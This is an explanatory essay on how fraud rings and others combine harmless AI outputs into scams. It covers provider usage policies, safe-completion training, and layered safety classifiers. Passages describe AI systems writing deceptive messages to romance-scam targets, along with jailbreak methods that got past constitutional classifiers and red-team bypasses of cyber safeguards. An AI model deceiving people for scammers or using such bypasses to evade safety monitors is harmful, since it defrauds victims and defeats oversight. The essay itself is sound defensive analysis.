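Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier service, a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers that offered several AI models and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Scammers used it to generate messages for their targets, but it left more of the work to people than the dating apps did. The apps also automated the assembly by sending Claude's messages directly to the people they deceived.

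### Remote workers with false identities

A job application can be fraudulent even if the applicant intends to do the job. North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities, which lets it earn money despite international sanctions. A cover letter for such a job looks like any other cover letter. The applicant lies about their name, career history and location, and later about who receives the salary.

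In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose behaviour matched these schemes, although it couldn't establish the users' nationalities or locations. It identified two likely groups. Core operators automatically generated résumés to suit particular job descriptions, and looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops that someone else would operate remotely. Apparent contractors filled in job applications and used ChatGPT to answer coding assignments and live interview questions.

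An honest applicant might ask for nearly all the help that the contractors requested, though some employers would object to live help in an interview. The core operators' requests were more suspicious, since few job seekers need a stranger to receive their laptop. OpenAI observed that using AI at every step probably made the operators more efficient but also exposed more of their work. A provider that supplies many parts of a fraud is more likely to understand it than one that supplies only a cover letter.

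Anthropic published a breakdown of how another set of suspected North Korean workers used Claude:

| Activity | Share of use |
|---|---:|
| Building the parts of websites and apps that users see | 61% |
| General programming | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
| Building server software | 3% |

About 90% of this use was programming, and Anthropic judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with someone already employed. The employers were apparently satisfied with the work. A reviewer could read most of these conversations and correctly conclude that a programmer was doing their job. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and extended its investigation with intelligence that others shared privately.

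Anthropic claims that the workers appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. If so, the uplift was very large, because North Korea previously had to train such workers for years. But Anthropic's records contain only the questions people asked Claude. A worker who asks what a text smiley means may still know a lot about programming, and any code written without help wouldn't appear in the records. The records are good evidence that the workers relied heavily on AI, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have done the job without it.

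Evidence from outside the conversation can be enough by itself to justify a ban. Anthropic banned two accounts belonging to a North Korean group that targets software developers with fake job offers before either had sent a request. The group was using internet addresses and domains that other companies had already reported.

### From persuasive text to completed fraud

The incident reports can't show how much AI writing helps a fraud succeed, because nobody observed the same fraud without it. Experiments can make that comparison, but most stop well before anyone sends money.

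The most detailed case concerns romance-baiting, in which scammers build an emotional relationship with a victim before steering them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with delays and small typing errors to make it seem human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks.

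Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human partners (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (roughly ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (roughly four).

The result is striking for such a small experiment, but it doesn't show that AI is more than twice as good at romance fraud. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. They recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may explain some of the difference. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than sending someone your savings.

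Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom were survivors of trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. The researchers began asking about AI partway through the interviews, and all 34 insiders interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model, and that managers reserved the final step of taking the victim's money for senior specialists.

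A hypothetical fraud ring shows why this matters for interpreting the experiment. The ring sends 10,000 messages, 2% of recipients reply, and 5% of those eventually pay, which gives ten victims. If AI improves the messages enough to double the replies and nothing else changes, there are 20 victims. But if the ring's specialists can handle only 12 victims in that time, the same improvement adds two victims instead of ten.

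Three widely used moderation tools, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting conversations that researchers ran through them. Such filters generally check for explicit harms like hate speech and harassment, and a scammer's messages can read as ordinary friendliness, such as asking about someone's day and remembering the answer.

Phishing experiments have a similar gap between reading a message and losing money. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to be internal worked as well as those by communications professionals. The paper also points out that much of the research covers only the messages and leaves out the websites they lead to. A criminal who already has a good writer may gain little from an equally good model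 except lower costs.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts, and another rated archived phishing emails. The AI-written emails aroused less suspicion. Personal details may explain part of the difference, because the more personalised of the 35 AI-written emails also tended to seem less suspicious (ρ = −0.49). The study therefore can't separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of knowing something about the target. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in AI-written messages and asked people what they would do. It calls the result "click intention", since choosing to open a link in a survey isn't the same as clicking on one.

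A capable model might also refuse. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026) tests whether models are willing to run a marketplace scam that takes a delivery fee, separately from whether they are able to. It also draws attention to cost, because an AI scammer has to pay for every conversation, just as a ring has to pay or feed its workers. Defenders can try to raise that cost. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) studies AI agents that pose as victims to collect information about scammers, who then have to work out which targets are real.

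Surveys of the public don't fill the gap either. Consumer Reports found that nine in ten Americans had encountered a cyber scam, according to CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, but many more people encounter a scam than lose money to one.

The payment can look as ordinary as the messages. When a scammer persuades someone to send money, the bank receives an instruction from the real customer, using the right password and the usual device. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* explains that this makes such scams harder to detect than account takeovers. It cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own the payment network Zelle reimbursed victims of these scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

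## How usage policies judge a component

A provider can't track a company profile once the fraud ring has copied it, so it has to decide in advance how its model should handle such requests. Its rules can forbid certain content or purposes, limit how detailed or dangerous an answer may be, or require whichever answer would be best across everyone likely to send the request. OpenAI and Anthropic use a mixture of these.

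The ring's request for a profile of a small trading company and its staff is a good test of all four. It mentions no victim or fraud, and a novelist, a teacher preparing an exercise or a founder about to register a firm could send the same request.

### Forbidding kinds of content

A ban on biographies of invented people would keep the ring from getting its profile, but it would also stop the novelist and the teacher. Content rules work best for material that is harmful no matter who has it, and there isn't much of that. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, only sexual content involving minors is off limits in every circumstance.

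OpenAI used to have broader rules of this type. According to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Spammers could use such tools, but so could any shop with a social media account. In October 2022, OpenAI switched to what it calls an outcomes-based approach.

The Model Spec's second tier of restricted content includes hazardous instructions and sensitive personal data. The model shouldn't supply this material itself, but it may translate, summarise or reformat it for a user who already has it, as long as it doesn't add or improve dangerous details. OpenAI reasons that someone who has the text gains little from a new version, and that many other tools could produce one.

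That argument about uplift is fairly convincing for hazardous instructions. It is weaker for fraud, where a translation can reach victims that the original couldn't. The ring's polite invitation isn't restricted content anyway, so the model would translate it even without the exception.

### Forbidding purposes

Usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up, mostly forbid using a model for certain purposes. OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbids "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", illicit activities, and the development or procurement of weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, forbids generating content for scams and developing software or components for operating weapons.

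In theory, this is the ideal rule for components. The ring breaks it by asking for the profile, while the novelist can ask for the profile without breaking it. The rule also covers the Russian procurement manager's price requests, however ordinary each one was, because Anthropic forbids using Claude to get around export controls on weapons and OpenAI forbids weapons procurement altogether.

But the model has to answer before anyone knows the purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's intent or what will happen to the answer. The Model Spec itself says that scams and spam are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they are "about how content is used after it is generated". OpenAI handles them mainly at the system level, with measures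 such as monitoring for unusual activity. A rule about purposes therefore lets the provider close the ring's account later, but rarely gives it a reason to refuse the request for the company profile.

OpenAI took the same position on gray-zone requests in its October 2025 threat report. It wrote that it "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" to catch offenders without disrupting ordinary users. This describes how its investigators work, but a model that receives one gray-zone request still has to answer or refuse.

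When a user reveals a purpose, it matters a great deal under the Model Spec. In one pair of examples, the user asks for the volume of a sphere. If the user merely describes the sphere as a bomb, the model should calculate the volume. If the user wants to build the bomb and is working out how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse. OpenAI also counts it as a violation to refuse and then give the volume of "just a sphere."

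The formula is in any school geometry book, so the refusal prevents almost no uplift. OpenAI's stated reason for it is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The rule therefore only slightly inconveniences an offender who is open about the plan, and has no effect on one who keeps quiet. It still helps against the many offenders who don't hide their aims, particularly when they want something harder to find than a formula.

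If a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer, OpenAI's model should assume the best and help. It should never ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A fraud ring would lie, so the question would mostly inconvenience honest people. The model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepts that a thief can pose as a shopkeeper. It calls this "not ideal" and treats it as misuse by a person, for which it may act against the account.

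Anthropic also judges a user's conduct separately from whether Claude answers. Under its policy, a customer whose request is blocked hasn't necessarily broken any rule, and a customer can break the rules through a series of requests that Claude answers.

A few clauses address combination directly. Anthropic forbids compiling personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without people's consent, when this serves another prohibited use. It also forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection.

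The most far-reaching clause of this sort is OpenAI's ban on customers using its models' outputs to train competing models. The ban, expanded in the latest revision, covers outputs obtained for another reason and later supplied for training, even if someone else does the training. OpenAI argues that training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards, which fits Kaunismaa and colleagues' finding that harmless answers can make another model more capable of harm. The clause also protects OpenAI's business, but it shows that a provider can write a rule about how people use ordinary answers after they leave its system, though enforcing such a rule is much harder.

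### Limiting how much an answer helps

If an honest and a dishonest user send the same text, the provider can give both an answer that would be safe even for the dishonest user to have. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls *safe completions*, for GPT-5 in 2025.

Earlier models learned to answer a request in full if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found this approach brittle. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical information about setting off fireworks material in two different wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other because it sounded more malicious. Given the wording o3 had answered, GPT-5 withheld the specifications and offered general guidance.

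The new training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, it practises on many requests and receives a reward for each answer:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A serious violation gets a safety score of 0, so its overall score is also 0, however helpful it is. A response that explains the risks or offers a useful alternative can get a good helpfulness score even when it doesn't do what the user asked. The next table applies the formula to invented scores.

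| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous procedure, in full | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Dangerous procedure, general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Dangerous procedure, bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Company profile, in full | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, the model refused requests that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy tests for "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Under this test, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods but not targeted troubleshooting for a thief. This is close to a test of uplift, but the paper doesn't quantify "materially". The new policy also keeps a rule about purpose, under which the model should refuse anyone who states a clear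 intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training. On about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, the version trained with the method gave safer answers to dual-use requests and did about as well as the other on harmless and malicious ones. The researchers also found GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, though the models differ in many other ways that could explain some of the gap.

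Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who hadn't read OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grading. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

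The gains in helpfulness on malicious requests look larger than they are. The automatic grading gave a bare refusal the lowest possible score, so a model that explains its refusals was bound to score higher. The improvement on dual-use requests is more important, and it makes safe completions a good answer to the problem of identical requests when the danger comes from the level of detail.

The ring's profile contains no dangerous detail to leave out. A vaguer profile would be less convincing to investors, but it would also be less useful to the novelist, and the profile isn't severe enough to justify the change. Code presents a similar problem. Some of the malware developer's pieces uploaded files, and a general overview of how to upload a file would be much less useful than a working program to both a criminal and a backup company.

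The safety score also depends only on the request and the final answer. In effect, the training rewards a model for writing each of the ring's components as well as it can. The researchers graded every answer separately, so their results don't show whether a user could combine several safe overviews into something closer to a full procedure. Glukhov and colleagues' bound gives some reason to worry, because it limits the leakage from each answer but lets the total grow with the number of answers.

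Later research has mostly tried to improve how models refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, does not change which requests the model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This is kinder to honest users who are refused, but it has no effect on components the model would have supplied anyway.

### Choosing the best answer for everyone who might ask

Anthropic's constitution, a 2026 document describing how Claude should think and behave, relies on the fourth kind of rule. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, it should consider everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. It should refuse tasks where misuse would be harmful enough, even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and help with some tasks where senders could do little damage, even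 if most of them have bad intentions.

Anthropic suggests that thinking in terms of policies also helps when someone splits a malicious task into innocent-looking pieces. This works for pieces that few honest people want, such as the malware developer's code for reading saved passwords. The company profile is harder to judge this way because many honest people want one.

The constitution also distinguishes direct from distant causes. Harm that Claude does itself counts for more than harm that happens through another person's free choice, which matches how most people assign blame. The profile is a distant cause, since the ring still has to decide to use it on somebody. The messages on GTG-15001's dating apps were much more direct, because Claude was writing to the people it deceived. But almost every component is a distant cause, including a component of a biological weapon, so the model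 can't use this distinction to decide which ones to supply without also considering how bad the result could be.

The fourth rule comes closest to the right test, but it can give a poor result when a model applies it to one component at a time. Suppose 1,000 people ask for each of three components: the message, the profile and the website. In each group, 980 are honest users and 20 are fraud rings, and the rings are the same 20 each time. An answer to an honest user is worth 1 unit. A ring with all three components has a 30% chance of stealing 300 units, so the expected harm is 90 units per ring. A ring missing any component can't steal anything.

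| Policy | Benefit to honest users | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supply all three | 2,940 | 1,800 | 1,140 |
| Refuse one, supply two | 1,960 | 0 | 1,960 |
| Refuse all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to refuse exactly one component, but a model that judges each component separately won't find it. If the model attributes all 90 units of harm to the profile, because the fraud would fail without it, then supplying the profile does 20 × 90 = 1,800 units of harm for 980 of benefit. The model refuses, and by the same reasoning it refuses the message and the website too. If it instead uses the Shapley value and attributes a third of the harm to the profile, supplying the profile does 600 units of harm for 980 of benefit, so the model supplies all three components.

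Someone therefore has to compare whole sets of policies and choose which component to withhold. The best choice is one that few honest people want and that scam rings can't easily get elsewhere. In the "False Witness" scam, the fake bar association cards would be an obvious candidate. But if a ring can get the refused component from another company, the refusal prevents nothing, and the provider does best by supplying all three. Whether to refuse the profile therefore depends on what competitors do, which no model can tell from the request.

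OpenAI and Anthropic also differ over how much to leave to the model's judgment. OpenAI argues for explicit rules even as models become more capable, because rules make behaviour more predictable and let the public debate particular decisions, and because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs are right. Anthropic sets a few absolute limits and otherwise relies more on weighing benefits and downsides. Under either approach, the model still lacks the other components. An offender can read a published rule and request components that stay just inside it. Judgment can adapt to an unusual request, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the model judged well.

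### What official guidance requires

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, can't require providers to test whether harmless answers become dangerous when combined, because NIST, the US standards agency, describes its contents as voluntary best practices. The document is the second public draft of the agency's guidelines. NIST revised the first draft after comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on ways to evaluate models.

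The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it has more force because companies that sign it can use it to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing those duties in August 2026. The code's safety and security chapter, meant for the most capable models, lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk to consider. That could cover someone who combines several companies' models.

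The code doesn't prescribe a test for users who combine harmless answers from separate conversations, but it accepts human uplift studies, which partly serve that purpose. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, measured the combined effect of everything the models had told beginners. Such a study can show that a model's answers are dangerous in total, but not which answers to withhold.

### Two older rules about harmless parts

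Lawmakers dealt with individually harmless parts long before AI. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank knows that several deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them up, so a customer who pays in $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report.

Splitting up transactions to avoid a report is also a crime, even when the money is honestly earned or the customer uses several banks. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew such splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person was trying to avoid the report.

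The other rule, in President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, allows officials to classify a compilation of items that are individually unclassified. The items must reveal something together that they don't reveal separately, and that new information must itself meet the standard for classification. For example, a base's fuel orders, cancelled leave and catering schedule might each be unremarkable but together reveal the date of a deployment.

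| What the rule relies on | Cash reports | Classified compilations | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known person | Banks check customers' identity | People with access have clearances | Usually only an account, which may be false, shared or resold |
| A way to combine the parts | Adding dollars | An official's judgment of what the items reveal | A reviewer's judgment, if the parts can be linked |
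| A threshold | More than $10,000 in a day | Expected damage to national security | "Meaningful facilitation", applied to single answers |
| Proof of intent | Needed to punish splitting, but not to file a report | Not needed | Sometimes available from what users type |

The banking rule works because money adds up. Ten deposits of $1,100 make $11,000 in any order, so a clerk can total them without guessing what the customer is planning. Components can't be totaled this way because a website, for example, may contribute nothing or everything depending on what else the ring has. A provider therefore can't assign points to each answer and act when an account reaches a hundred.

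Providers also know much less about their customers than banks do. OpenAI once required developers to register their applications, so it knew something about who was building what, but it dropped the requirement in November 2022. Both companies now verify some users who want fewer restrictions, but a fraud ring that needs only a translation has no reason to apply. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, but a user's age doesn't show whether a company profile is for a novel or a fraud.

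Anthropic's ban on using several accounts to avoid detection is roughly equivalent to the offence of splitting transactions to avoid bank reporting. Prosecutors can often infer a customer's intent from a run of deposits just under $10,000, since few people have another reason to deposit $9,500 every day. Dividing a software project is weaker evidence of intent, because honest programmers do it too.

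The secrecy rule is a closer match to the composition problem, because officials applying it consider what the parts reveal together. A reviewer with the ring's message, profile and website could do the same. But an official who classifies a compilation has all the items and usually knows the secret they would reveal, while a provider has only the components it supplied. The order also applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, so it can't stop an outsider from piecing together the same secret from published sources.

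Both rules can act on weak evidence because a false alarm does little harm. When a shopkeeper deposits $11,000 of honest takings, the bank files a form and accepts the money. When an official classifies a harmless compilation, the government mostly inconveniences its own staff and contractors. But when a provider refuses the novelist a company profile, it denies help to a customer who has done nothing wrong. The provider could copy the bank by supplying the profile and keeping a record for later comparison, but then the ring would get its profile too.

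## Classifiers that weigh how an answer could be used

A provider's rules have more effect if a classifier also applies them while the main model is answering. Most classifiers label text as harmful or harmless. To judge text that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination, a classifier would also have to estimate what the user is likely to make with it. That estimate depends on how much of the conversation the classifier receives.

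Suppose a user mentions a bank's website and asks a model for a text message telling the bank's customers that their accounts were locked. The user then asks for a login page like the one on that website. A classifier that receives only the second request can't identify the website. A classifier that receives only the answer can detect the bank's name and logo, but the bank's own web designers might have ordered the same page. A classifier that receives the whole conversation can connect the page to the text message, which gives the provider a good reason to withhold the page.

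Checking the request lets a provider stop before the model writes anything, at the price of guessing what the answer will contain. Checking the answer removes the guess but loses whatever the user said about its purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the recall of both checks on a deliberately hard test set:

| Subject | Checking the prompt | Checking the answer | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
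| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts every case that either check caught, the second check helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. If the two checks missed cases independently, together they would have caught about 95% of the cybersecurity cases. They caught under 81%, so the prompt check missed nearly everything that the answer check missed. OpenAI doesn't explain this overlap, but one possible reason is that security testers and criminals ask for similar code in similar words, so neither the prompt nor the answer gives much evidence of which one is asking. The card doesn't report the checks' precision, so we can't tell how many harmless conversations they flagged.

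### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content, separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. The system cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to less than 5%.

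Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that users could get past the earlier constitutional classifiers by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting an answer whose meaning was clear only beside the request. Such disguises also made the model less useful, with its accuracy on a hard science test falling from 74% to 49% under one disguise and 32% under another.

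The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, reading each batch along with the conversation so far. It needed no special training, because a classifier trained on requests also worked on exchanges. But it took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced.

To save money, the researchers use a cheap check to select which exchanges the stronger, more expensive classifier will examine. The cheap check never refuses anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

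In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies the main model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

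The researchers ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

To measure robustness, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious flaw if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

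| System | Relative running cost | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

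The fall in cost is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few flaws. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Between campaigns, Anthropic also changed the payments and half of the questions, and started giving testers sample questions and marking schemes. Those changes probably made the later tests harder to pass, which counts in favour of the newer systems.

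No tester got all eight answers out of either of the last two systems. However, with a lot of effort and automated tools, experts working outside the payment scheme found a general method against the third system in the table.

The final system doesn't have the lowest refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% rate with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. But their rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. These rates also include both correct refusals and false positives, which the paper doesn't separate.

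### Harmless beginnings

The probe has to score each moment of an exchange, but the labels in its training data cover whole exchanges. Two exchanges might begin with the same chemistry lesson, after which only one turns to weapons. If training treated every moment alike, the probe would learn to give the lesson a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each moment a weight that depends on the probe's own score for it:

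**weight of a moment = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all moments**

A positive score means the probe classifies the exchange as harmful at that moment. If three moments score −4, −4 and 2, the third gets 99.5% of the weight, so the probe can score the early part of an exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later turns bad. A high positive score in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that one odd word can't set off an alarm.

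This suits a system that can cut off an answer halfway, but it also lets early components through. If a conversation starts to look suspicious at the third component, the user already has the first two, and the provider can withhold only the third. Withholding it is enough if the harm requires all three and the user can't get the third elsewhere.

The exchange classifier also solves a narrower problem than judging outputs that become dangerous in combination. Because it sees the whole exchange, it can recognise disguised forbidden content, but the fraud ring's polite invitation contains none. Anthropic tested the system only on weapons questions, where the answer itself is usually dangerous.

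### Classifiers that read a policy

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the rules used to label them. To change the rules, a provider has to produce new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from written rules but still need retraining when those rules change. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, it rewrote the rules over several weeks to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

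OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a different kind of classifier, an open-weight reasoning model that receives a written policy along with the content to be judged. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a label. A developer changes the rules by editing the policy, so a gaming forum, for example, can write its own definition of cheating. OpenAI developed the method for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

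This design suits components because a policy can contain conditions. For example, a policy might allow login pages in general but prohibit copies of a real bank's page unless the conversation gives good evidence that the user works for the bank. A conventional classifier could learn the same distinction, but it would need many examples of each case.

The published scores are modest. In one test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label was right. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the internal tool 52.2%, and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%. This scoring method understates how accurate the models are on individual policies. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would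 get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from these scores.

OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a reviewer who reads it to check a decision may find a rule that isn't in the policy.

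Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It therefore runs a fast check before the reasoning model, as Anthropic does with its probe. OpenAI's check flags messages by subject, while Anthropic's probe flags signs of harm.

OpenAI describes the reasoning model that monitors Astra as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard". SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. But it allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. These results cover both the model's own refusals and the classifiers, and don't show how much each contributed.

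The UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 and found general ways past them in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but says the institute expects further testing to find more.

### A rule for plausible assembly

These systems mostly check an answer against a list of forbidden or risky content. A provider that wanted to weigh what might happen to a harmless answer could use a simple rule, and refuse when

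**p × u × s > b**

Here p is the probability that the user will use the answer to cause harm, and u is the uplift, meaning how much the answer raises the chance that the harmful attempt succeeds. The severity s is how much damage a successful attempt would do, and b is the benefit lost by refusing, averaged over everyone who sends such a request. Any unit works for s and b, as long as both use the same one.

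The next table applies the rule to two login pages, with invented values.

| Request | p | u | s | Expected harm | Benefit lost | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Copy of a named bank's login page | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 3 | 1 | Refuse |
| Generic login page | 0.001 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 | Answer |

The two pages may contain almost the same code. Only the probability of harmful use differs, because every website with accounts needs a login page, but few honest people need a copy of a bank's. With this uplift and severity, refusing is better whenever p is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 50), or 10%. The classifier doesn't need an exact probability for either page, since both are far from 10%.

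The uplift is easier to dispute. Anyone with a web browser can save a copy of a public page, so the true uplift might be 0.02 instead of 0.2. The expected harm of copying the bank's page would then be 0.3, and the rule would favour answering. A provider could still refuse for other reasons, such as not wanting its model to imitate a bank's page, but it shouldn't claim that the refusal prevents much fraud.

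The terms should be multiplied when deciding whether to answer, so that a zero in any term makes the product zero, because withholding a useless answer protects nobody. Adding the terms, as Guru and colleagues did in their risk score, makes sense for choosing which accounts to investigate.

Earlier messages affect the decision by changing p. Suppose a user asks for a generic login page after requesting a text message that tells a bank's customers their accounts are locked. If that earlier request is 200 times as common among people who will misuse a login page as among those who won't, the odds of misuse rise from 1 to 999 to 200 to 999, or a probability of about 17%. The expected harm becomes 1.7, and the provider should refuse a page it would have supplied without the earlier request. To change the decision, an earlier request would have to be at least 111 times as common among misusers.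 A vague hint, such as an interest in banking, would fall far below that ratio.

Providers also have options between a full answer and a refusal. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model. Suppose the weaker model gives a user 80% of the benefit and a tenth of the uplift. With the values above, switching models gives up 0.2 units of benefit and prevents 0.18 × 50 × p units of harm, so it is better than a full answer once p exceeds about 2%. Refusing is better than a full answer only once p exceeds 10%. But for the login page, switching would prevent no harm, because a weaker model can copy a web page just as well.

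Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 already use something like the uplift term. The company sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, partly by comparing how much an answer would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. It wants to block the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is much less concerned about flaws they can. The same answer can therefore move to a different category over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that could be tricked into finding it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Finding it would not help them today, because every security scanner detects it.

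The probability term is harder to estimate. Professional testers break into their clients' systems with the same techniques that criminals use, and according to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Because a conversation rarely proves either, the company aims to block this whole category on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known users.

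### What the classifier has to find out

To estimate the terms of the rule, a classifier has to answer four questions about a component.

| Question | Copy of a named bank's page | Generic login page |
|---|---|---|
| Which complements are missing? | A way to bring customers to the page, and a way to take their money | The same, and an imitation of a real organisation |
| How hard are they to get? | Fairly easy for an established fraud ring, harder for a beginner | The same |
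| How specific is the answer to a victim or target? | It names the bank whose customers it would deceive | It names nobody |
| How many honest users want it? | Few, such as the bank's own designers and people who train staff to spot phishing | Nearly everyone who builds a website |

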